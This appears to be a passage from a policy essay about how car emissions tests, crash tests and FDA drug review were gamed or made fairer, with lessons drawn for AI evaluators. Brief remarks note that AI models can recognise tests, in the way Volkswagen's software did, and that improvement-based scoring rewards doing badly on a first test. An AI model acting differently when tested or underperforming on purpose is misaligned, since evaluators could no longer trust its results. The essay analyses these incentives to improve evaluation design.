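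In 2009 the EU set binding targets for carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions, based on this test and backed by penalties. Average official emissions had been falling by about 1% a year, and then began falling by about 3% a year. The industry met its 2015 target two years early.

### The gap between laboratory and road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, checked whether drivers were getting these savings. Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, combined fuel records for about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries, including company fuel cards, motoring magazines and websites where drivers log their fuel. They measured the gap as

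(real-world emissions − official emissions) / official emissions.

The average gap rose from about 8% for cars from 2001 to 39% for those from 2017, with little change after 2015. An earlier edition, ICCT (2016), put the 2015 figure at 42%. The size of the gap depends on how people drive. When a Spanish website lowered the top speed in its road tests and started them later in the morning, the gap fell by 18 percentage points for cars it tested both ways. The upward trend is more certain because it appeared in all 15 sources.

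Tietge and colleagues used one German website, Spritmonitor.de, to estimate how much of the official progress was real.

| Average CO₂ emissions of new EU cars | 2001 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 170 g/km | 119 g/km | −30% |
| Estimated on the road | 182 g/km | 163 g/km | −10% |

Official emissions fell by 51 g/km and estimated real emissions by 19, so a little over a third of the improvement was real.

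The gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, which suggests that engineers were designing for the test. Tietge and colleagues cited one study that attributed more than half of the gap to flexibilities in laboratory testing, and another that attributed more than a third to the manufacturers' resistance figures. Drivers' habits could not explain the gap's growth. The gap grew more slowly in the United States and Japan, according to ICCT (2017).

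The flexibilities were unfair to any manufacturer that used them sparingly. Suppose two companies' cars both emit 160 g/km on the road. If one company's car measures 125 g/km in the laboratory and the other's measures a more realistic 140, only the first meets a target of 130. The second company has to spend money on cleaner engines, even though its cars emit no more on the road than the first company's.

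### Volkswagen's software

Taking advantage of the flexibilities was generally legal. A car tuned this way might save less fuel on the road than in the laboratory, but unlike Volkswagen's diesel cars, it didn't switch to a different mode for the test. Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to health. Such software is known in US law as a "defeat device" and is banned.

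The software monitored the car's steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, said these inputs "precisely track" the federal test procedure. This made a fixed test easy to recognise, and repeating it more carefully would not have exposed the software, because the car would have passed every time. AI models can also recognise tests, even if nobody has programmed them to.

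#### How road measurements exposed it

The ICCT hired West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads. The university received about $69,000 for the work, according to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers. The researchers put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on five routes in California, covering motorways, cities and hills (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). California's air regulator also tested two of the cars, A and B, in its laboratory.

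| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | Under the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | Under the limit |
| C | Within the limit, except about 10 times over it in the hills | Not part of the laboratory tests |

The laboratory test included a cold start, when a diesel car normally pollutes more. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have helped cars A and B. Car C used the same type of pollution control as B and met the limit on most routes, which suggests that the technology could work outside a laboratory. The results also depended on the route. Car C would have passed if the researchers had avoided the hills, and B met the limit on flat stretches of motorway with cruise control on.

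Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers and warned against generalising from three cars. They measured a large discrepancy but did not identify its cause. The university later confirmed in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) that cars A and B were Volkswagens. California's regulator continued the investigation, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained defeat devices.

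By then the company had been selling such cars in the United States since the 2009 model year. The EPA's case eventually covered about 590,000 of them. An inexpensive independent check had found excess emissions that years of official laboratory tests missed. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion in civil penalties and related claims.

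### New tests and fuel meters

A week after accusing Volkswagen of using defeat devices, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add checks for such devices and no longer rely only on laboratory tests, as NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reported.

The EU replaced the old cycle with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. The new test is longer and faster and accounts for optional extras, according to The Irish Times' *EU could be preparing tougher car emissions rules* (2024). Manufacturers can still design for it because it is a known laboratory test.

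The change also gave manufacturers a temporary reason to want high emissions results. The EU planned to set later targets as percentage cuts from each manufacturer's early WLTP results, so a higher starting figure would make the targets easier to meet. The clean-transport campaign group Transport & Environment calculated in *Ending the cheating and collusion* that raising the results by 10 g/km would cancel more than half of the fuel savings expected by 2025. An AI evaluator that judges developers by their improvement since a first test would give them the same reason to do badly on that test.

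The EU also introduced road tests for nitrogen oxides, which became compulsory for most new cars in September 2019. Planning had started before the Volkswagen scandal. ICCT (2014), a report on 15 diesel cars, got most of its European data from members of the group that was preparing these tests. Traffic, hills and weather vary between trips on public roads, so software can't detect a test just by recognizing a familiar pattern of speeds. The tests limit nitrogen oxides but don't set a car's official CO₂ figure.

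The EU relies on fuel meters to monitor CO₂ emissions. Every new combustion or hybrid car registered since 2021 has had to record its fuel use and distance travelled throughout its life, so the data isn't limited to laboratory tests that manufacturers can prepare for. National authorities must also check official figures by testing cars already in use, according to the European Commission.

### The gap that remains

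In *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) analysed meter data from almost 8 million cars. Cars with combustion engines, including ordinary hybrids, emitted 18% more CO2 than their official figures if registered in 2021 and 19% more if registered in 2023. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reported that the Commission's first estimate of the gap for 2021, based on fewer cars, was 23.7% for petrol and 18.1% for diesel.

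The 19% and the earlier 39% come from different kinds of data, but Spritmonitor.de covers both tests. The gap in its data fell from about 37% for cars from 2016 to 11–12% for those from 2021 to 2023. Its users mostly drive private cars, which use less fuel than company cars, so its figures probably understate the gap for all cars. Still, the new test clearly made the official figures much more realistic.

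Plug-in hybrids, which can run on a charged battery or on fuel, are a much bigger problem. Those registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official figure, mainly because the official calculation greatly overestimates how much people drive them on electricity. Suppose a car emits 150 g/km when its engine is running and nothing on battery power. If the calculation uses a battery share of 80% of travel, the official figure is 30 g/km. If drivers use the battery for only 30%, the car actually averages 105 g/km, which is 3.5 times the official figure even if the laboratory measured both modes perfectly.

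The EU plans to correct this assumption in 2027, but carmakers want it to cancel the change, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*. The article cites a Transport & Environment analysis of 220,000 plug-in hybrids registered in 2024, which emitted 145 g/km on average, compared with an official figure of 24 g/km.

These errors affect the climate as well as the ranking of manufacturers. Díaz and colleagues estimated that real emissions from new cars with combustion engines, including plug-in hybrids, fell by just 1% between 2018 and 2023, while official emissions fell by 16%. They want the EU to lower a manufacturer's future emissions targets if the gap between its cars' real and official emissions grows, so that it gains nothing from misleading laboratory results. The EU is already considering a similar correction from 2030.

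All the meter data published so far have come through the manufacturers, although governments began collecting their own in 2023. Manufacturers must prove that their meters are accurate, but independent readings would make selective reporting easier to detect.

### A crash test on one side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, introduced its small-overlap test in 2012. In the test, a quarter of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour, as if the front corner had struck a tree. The impact misses most of the structure that normally absorbs a crash. IIHS tested the driver's side because many cars carry only a driver.

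Only about 10% of the first cars IIHS tested earned a "good" rating, and 40% were rated "poor". Manufacturers responded quickly. By June 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

For that study, IIHS crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings.

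| Model | Passenger-side result | Did both sides look alike? |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Yes |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Yes |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Yes |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Yes |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | No |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Yes |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | No |

In the RAV4, the barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver-side test, and the door opened. In the Rogue, a pillar that holds the door tore off completely. Inspection alone would not have found the weak cars, because the Forester and CX-5 looked the same on both sides under their bumper covers but had much more damage on the passenger's side. IIHS thought their makers had probably used different or thicker material on the driver's side.

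Seven models are a small sample, and the test doesn't explain every difference between the driver's and passenger's sides. The Tucson and CR-V did only slightly worse on the passenger's side, which could be normal variation between crashes. The Encore's structure was equally strong on both sides, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags.

IIHS also tested the passenger's side of the RAV4 and CR-V with an older test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier. Both cars did well. That test is also used in countries that drive on the left, where the driver sits on the other side, so manufacturers had reason to protect both sides. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test. The comparison is good evidence that the RAV4's weakness came from what testers measured rather than from a general difficulty in protecting passengers.

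No manufacturer had cheated, and IIHS had even encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. Toyota said it had done so instead of waiting to redesign both sides, according to the Cars.com article *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test*. This was a reasonable choice for a few years because it protected drivers sooner, but a buyer who saw a "good" rating might have assumed it also covered the passenger.

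### Rating the passenger's side

IIHS said in 2016 that it might start rating passenger protection, and it did so the next year. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) rated one of the other three cars acceptable and two marginal. None of the cars had a marginal or poor structure. Many had new passenger airbags that seemed designed for the test, so the announcement alone had probably changed some designs.

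Small SUVs aren't directly comparable to midsize cars, but they improved too. According to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*, five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings in a later round, compared with one of seven in 2016. By 2023, almost every vehicle IIHS tested earned good ratings on both sides.

The improvement also shows up in real crashes. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones, after adjusting for vehicle type, vehicle weight and driver characteristics. Drivers of acceptable-rated vehicles were 11% less likely to die, so moving from acceptable to good made little measurable difference. The benefit in small-overlap crashes is probably larger, because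 these figures cover all frontal crashes.

IIHS (2026) estimates that five of its crash tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024, assuming that the share of good-rated vehicles would never have risen without the tests. Manufacturers would surely have made some safety improvements anyway, so the true number is probably lower.

### When preparing for a test is useful

Secrecy would have made the crash test less useful, because manufacturers needed to know about the weakness before they could fix it. Stronger steel protects the driver on every journey, whereas an understated resistance figure improves only the laboratory result. An evaluator can therefore reveal more about a test if the easiest way to pass is to make the product better. That may be true of some AI safeguard tests, but it is rarely true of a list of questions that a developer can train on.

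IIHS got broader improvements from a published roof-strength test by choosing the left or right side at random. Manufacturers reinforced both sides as a result, as Mays explained in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*. A company that strengthened only one side would have had a 50% chance of failing. But if IIHS drew a side separately for each car, two cars reinforced only on the same side could get different ratings. Drawing one side for every competitor, after they had all finished their designs, would be fairer.

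An AI evaluator could publish ten kinds of task, wait until each developer had submitted its model, then draw three and use them for everyone. Developers would have to prepare for all ten. The draw wouldn't help with a danger missing from the list, just as choosing between the left and right sides of a car for a crash test would never reveal a problem in the back seat. IIHS added rear passengers to one of its frontal tests only in 2022.

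Less predictable tests can still treat competitors equally. The Swedish magazine *auto motor & sport* measures fuel use on open roads, where traffic and weather change from day to day. When it tests several cars, it drives them in a convoy and has the drivers swap cars along the way, so conditions are nearly the same for every car, even though they may never occur again. An AI evaluator could likewise give every model in a comparison the same new, unpublished tasks at the same time, with the same staff working on each model.

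## Queues and private advice in drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies can sell in the United States. Competitors often have applications for the same drug waiting at the same time, and the agency advises many of them in private. In the late 1980s, some FDA staff took money and gifts from generic drug makers and favored certain companies.

### Why first place was worth money

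A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name medicine, sold by other companies after the patent expires. Its maker can get approval without repeating the original trials, mainly by showing that it can manufacture the drug properly and that the drug is bioequivalent, meaning that the body absorbs it as fast and as fully as the brand-name version.

Several companies may sell nearly identical copies of a drug, so the timing of approval matters a lot. In a lawsuit against its rivals, the generic drug maker Mylan explained that the first company to win approval supplies all the opening orders and usually keeps a large share of sales after others arrive (summarised in *Mylan Laboratories, Inc. v. AKZO, NV*, US District Court for the District of Maryland, 1991).

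Prosecutors charged one man with giving $1,000 to Charles Chang, who ran one of the FDA's review branches, and charged an executive of Par Pharmaceutical with giving Chang $500 on the same day in 1987, according to Pink Sheet's *GENERIC DRUG PROBE INCLUDES TWO MORE FDAers BEING INVESTIGATED BY US ATTORNEY*. Par and its subsidiary Quad pleaded guilty. Mylan sought at least $200 million in damages from 19 defendants and also alleged that FDA staff had passed its confidential information to competitors.

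Some of the favouritism may have had nothing to do with money. Chang told Congress that he "sometimes tried to help some of the smaller companies" by giving their applications to faster reviewers, Pink Sheet reported. Mylan testified that the FDA had delayed its version of the sedative clorazepate so that Able Labs, a new company, could reach the market sooner. A company delayed in this way would lose the same sales as if a rival had paid a bribe, even if the official thought the delay was good for competition.

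### How a competitor exposed the scandal

Mylan couldn't understand why it was failing to get approvals, so in 1987 it hired a private investigator. He searched Chang's rubbish and found evidence that American Therapeutics had given Chang furniture and a free trip (Associated Press, *Generic Drug Industry Still Facing Fallout Of Probe*, 1992). A congressional subcommittee received allegations of favouritism the next year and asked government investigators to look into them. Like Kaplan with the GRE, Mylan had a commercial motive but found a real problem.

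The investigators also discovered that companies had falsified their evidence, some by submitting the brand-name product for bioequivalence testing as if it were their own. This almost guarantees a pass, because the test compares the brand-name drug with itself. Par recalled its copy of Maxzide, a blood pressure drug, over a sample switch during an FDA inspection, according to Citeline's *PARs GENERIC VERSION OF MAXZIDE RECALLED JULY 24 DUE TO SAMPLE SWITCH*.

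In November 1990 the FDA began requiring companies and laboratories to keep samples of tested products for five years. FDA inspectors would collect some of the samples before approval, and the agency's own laboratory would test them.

By July 1992, courts had convicted eight companies and 29 people, including five FDA employees. Mylan had less success in its own lawsuit. The judge thought any one of several objections would defeat its antitrust claims. One was that antitrust law doesn't cover attempts to win a favourable government decision, even by improper means. A company that loses its place in a queue through corruption may therefore find it hard to get compensation from the rival that overtook it.

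### Making the queue fair

The FDA already had a "first-in, first-reviewed" policy, but each reviewer had a separate queue. In 1992, the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, reported in its *Follow-Up Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Generic Drug Approval Process* that branch chiefs could still favour a company by choosing its reviewer. In May 1991, reviewers' backlogs ranged from 5 to 53 applications. If every reviewer finished one application a week, a new one would wait five weeks in the shortest queue and about a year in the longest.

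The inspector general found five applications from 1989 and early 1990 that had been waiting between 378 and 599 days. Reviewers had finished their first review of five later applications in 158 to 217 days. The inspectors picked these examples, so they don't show how often later applications moved ahead of earlier ones.

Giving rival applications to the same reviewer also created a risk of favoritism. The FDA said it avoided this practice, but one branch chief gave a single reviewer five companies' applications for the painkiller ketoprofen that had all arrived on the same day. Because almost every first review ended with a letter listing faults, a dishonest reviewer could give one company a head start on corrections by telling it about its faults early. The reviewer could also examine that company's application less thoroughly than the others.

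From 8 June 1992, each FDA branch kept a single queue and gave the oldest unreviewed application to the next available reviewer. The FDA called this random assignment, although applications were assigned in order. It allowed exceptions for new reviewers, conflicts of interest from earlier jobs and applications that needed special expertise. A supervisor had to approve any other exception and record the reason. NIST's first-come queue for AI models could develop the FDA's earlier problem if each tester kept a separate backlog.

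Even with a fair queue, some applications could get a stricter review than others. Independent consultants found in 1991 that the FDA had no common standards for its reviewers, so "what is important to one may be trivial to another". When the inspector general reported in September 1992, the agency was still working on written standards and independent checks of finished reviews.

### The 1992 law

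In May 1992, the US *Generic Drug Enforcement Act* gave the government new ways to punish fraud in drug applications. If a court convicts a company of a federal felony connected with a generic drug application, the government must ban it from submitting more generic applications for one to ten years. A second offence within ten years brings a permanent ban. The ban is compulsory only for companies convicted after the law took effect, but the government may also ban those convicted earlier.

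Individuals face a permanent ban from working in any capacity for a company with an approved or pending drug, though they can get it shortened by helping investigators. A company that employs a banned person can be fined up to $1 million. The law also lets the government ban senior managers who knew about certain crimes and didn't report them.

The government can refuse to approve a company's generic drugs for up to 18 months before any conviction if the company is under criminal investigation, the government finds that it paid a bribe or repeatedly lied, and there are serious doubts about its data or the approval process. The government must give the company a chance to be heard within 10 days. That is a more definite procedure than Anthropic got when the US government restricted its models in June 2026.

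The scandal and the tighter rules also did harm. Analysts told the Associated Press that new generics were harder to get approved and that about 20% of the industry had disappeared. Some of those companies had cheated, but honest ones also faced more paperwork, and patients may have waited longer for cheaper drugs.

### Private questions and public guidance

The FDA now has formal procedures for giving advice. A company developing a new drug can request a meeting and send in questions and background material. The agency aims to hold the meeting within 30 days if the company can't proceed without an answer, and within 75 days for many general questions. It then issues written minutes within 30 days. Makers of generic drugs can send short technical questions in writing, and the agency aims to answer most of them within 60 or 120 days, depending on their difficulty.

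Meeting minutes protect both the FDA and the drug company if they later disagree about what the FDA said. They also let a supervisor or auditor check whether two rivals got different answers to the same question. A government evaluator that advises AI developers in informal calls has no such record.

FDA staff often know things about one company's product that would help a competitor, such as why a tablet failed. They can't reveal this information, and the agency's regulations normally forbid it even to confirm that an unapproved application exists unless the company has made that public. But the agency can publish the scientific method it expects everyone to use. For generics, it publishes product-specific guidance on how to show that a copy of a particular drug is bioequivalent.

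In 2006, for example, the FDA told companies that had asked about generic capsules of the antibiotic vancomycin that a laboratory test of how the capsules dissolve could replace a study in patients. ViroPharma, which sold the brand-name version, found out and objected. In December 2008 the FDA published draft guidance that recommended the laboratory test for capsules with the same inactive ingredients in the same amounts as ViroPharma's. It approved the first generic versions in 2012.

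The guidance specified which test every company should run without revealing who had asked or how any of them made its capsules. But it came more than two years after the private advice. ViroPharma's public objection had alerted other companies in the meantime, but such objections are not a reliable way to keep competitors informed. A state evaluator could avoid this delay by publishing general answers as soon as it gives them, as NIST can for face recognition vendors.

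An agency can also base general guidance on mistakes that applicants often repeat. According to Mondaq's *OIG Reports on FDA Generic Drug Review Process*, the HHS inspector general urged the FDA in 2008 to identify common faults in generic drug applications and give the industry more advice about them. Such advice would help newcomers most, because a company that has submitted dozens of applications already knows many of the usual objections.

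### Whether experienced companies gain more

Big companies can afford specialists who know what to ask in an FDA meeting and how to interpret a vague answer. That probably gives them an advantage, but it is hard to measure, because if experienced companies do better after meetings, the reason may be better drugs or data. A useful study would compare companies of different sizes with similar products and check whether they got the same access and equally clear answers.

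There is better evidence that the FDA's written feedback has been inconsistent. GAO, Congress's audit office, examined documents from the first reviews of 35 generic drug applications from 2017 and 2018. It recommended that the FDA do more to address inconsistency in its comments to applicants, and HHS agreed. GAO chose the applications to include a variety of experiences, so they can't show how common the problem was or whether it affected small companies more. However, an experienced company would be more likely to notice an unusual comment and challenge it.

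### Publishing rejection letters

When the FDA decides it can't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. It long treated these letters as confidential, which let companies choose what to tell the public. According to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, FDA researchers in 2015 compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases mentioned only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons, or about 14%.

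The FDA began publishing letters in 2025 and argued in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) that selective disclosure could mislead patients and investors. Publication also helps competitors, especially new ones, learn from another company's failure without needing staff who have worked at the FDA.

The FDA has had difficulty keeping up its publication of complete response letters. It paused the releases in April 2026 after a law firm, acting for an unnamed drug maker, asked it to warn companies before publishing their letters. It confirmed the pause in July and resumed publication days later. By 12 November it appeared to have stopped again (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

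Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations, according to RAPS's *Expert*. Publication may also hinder discussion with applicants, according to the article's headline. The agency plans a new rule to allow publication, according to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, said he had decided against publishing the letters because removing trade secrets takes a lot of work.

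Advance notice seems reasonable, since a company may spot a trade secret that FDA staff have missed. But it needs a short deadline, or companies could use it to delay bad news. An AI evaluator could reduce the work by writing two documents from the start, a general explanation for publication and a private appendix with test items and details of the model.

### Priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA also launched the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, which aimed to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two for drugs awarded a voucher. By November 2026 the agency had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). If being first is worth as much as Mylan said, approval eight months sooner could give a drug a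 large advantage over a competing treatment.

Giving some drugs priority can be fair. It is reasonable to review a new treatment for a deadly disease before another version of an existing drug. To qualify, a product had to serve at least one of five national priorities, such as affordability, manufacturing in the United States or a large unmet medical need. Many drugs could meet such broad criteria, which left officials a lot of choice.

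Critics of the FDA's voucher programme complained that officials had handpicked drugs and might be favouring companies that met President Trump's demands, for example by lowering prices. *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026) quotes Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor, who called the programme "the worst of both worlds" because it risked political influence and many of the drugs might have qualified for other fast routes anyway. These concerns are not proof that any company bought a faster review. The FDA said it held voucher drugs to its usual approval standards.

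Industry groups also wanted more openness, as RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program* reported in July 2026. In November, Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the programme. HHS said the programme was continuing, but the FDA had awarded no vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May. One source said companies could still apply but their applications would not advance.

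A government may likewise have good reason to test an unusually dangerous AI model before others. It could publish criteria for priority that are narrow enough for an outsider to apply, and record each exception, as the FDA's generic drug branches had to do after 1992.

### Why drug trials are different

Drug companies run most trials themselves and normally know in advance what each trial will measure. This does little harm, because a company can't train patients to survive longer the way an AI developer can train a model on test items. The company can choose a measure or group of patients that favors its drug, but the FDA can object to that before the trial starts.

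The FDA can be much more open about its tests than an AI evaluator can, because the main secrets it holds belong to the applicants. An AI evaluator has to protect its own test items as well as the developers' secrets, so its public guidance can cover only matters that don't reveal those items, such as how long a model may work on a task or which tools it may use.

Generic drugs are also judged against a fixed standard, the brand-name medicine they copy. Ten companies can all match the same medicine, and telling one of them how to prove the match doesn't make the others' results less accurate. But if an AI evaluator ranks models against each other, private advice to one developer can change every competitor's rank.
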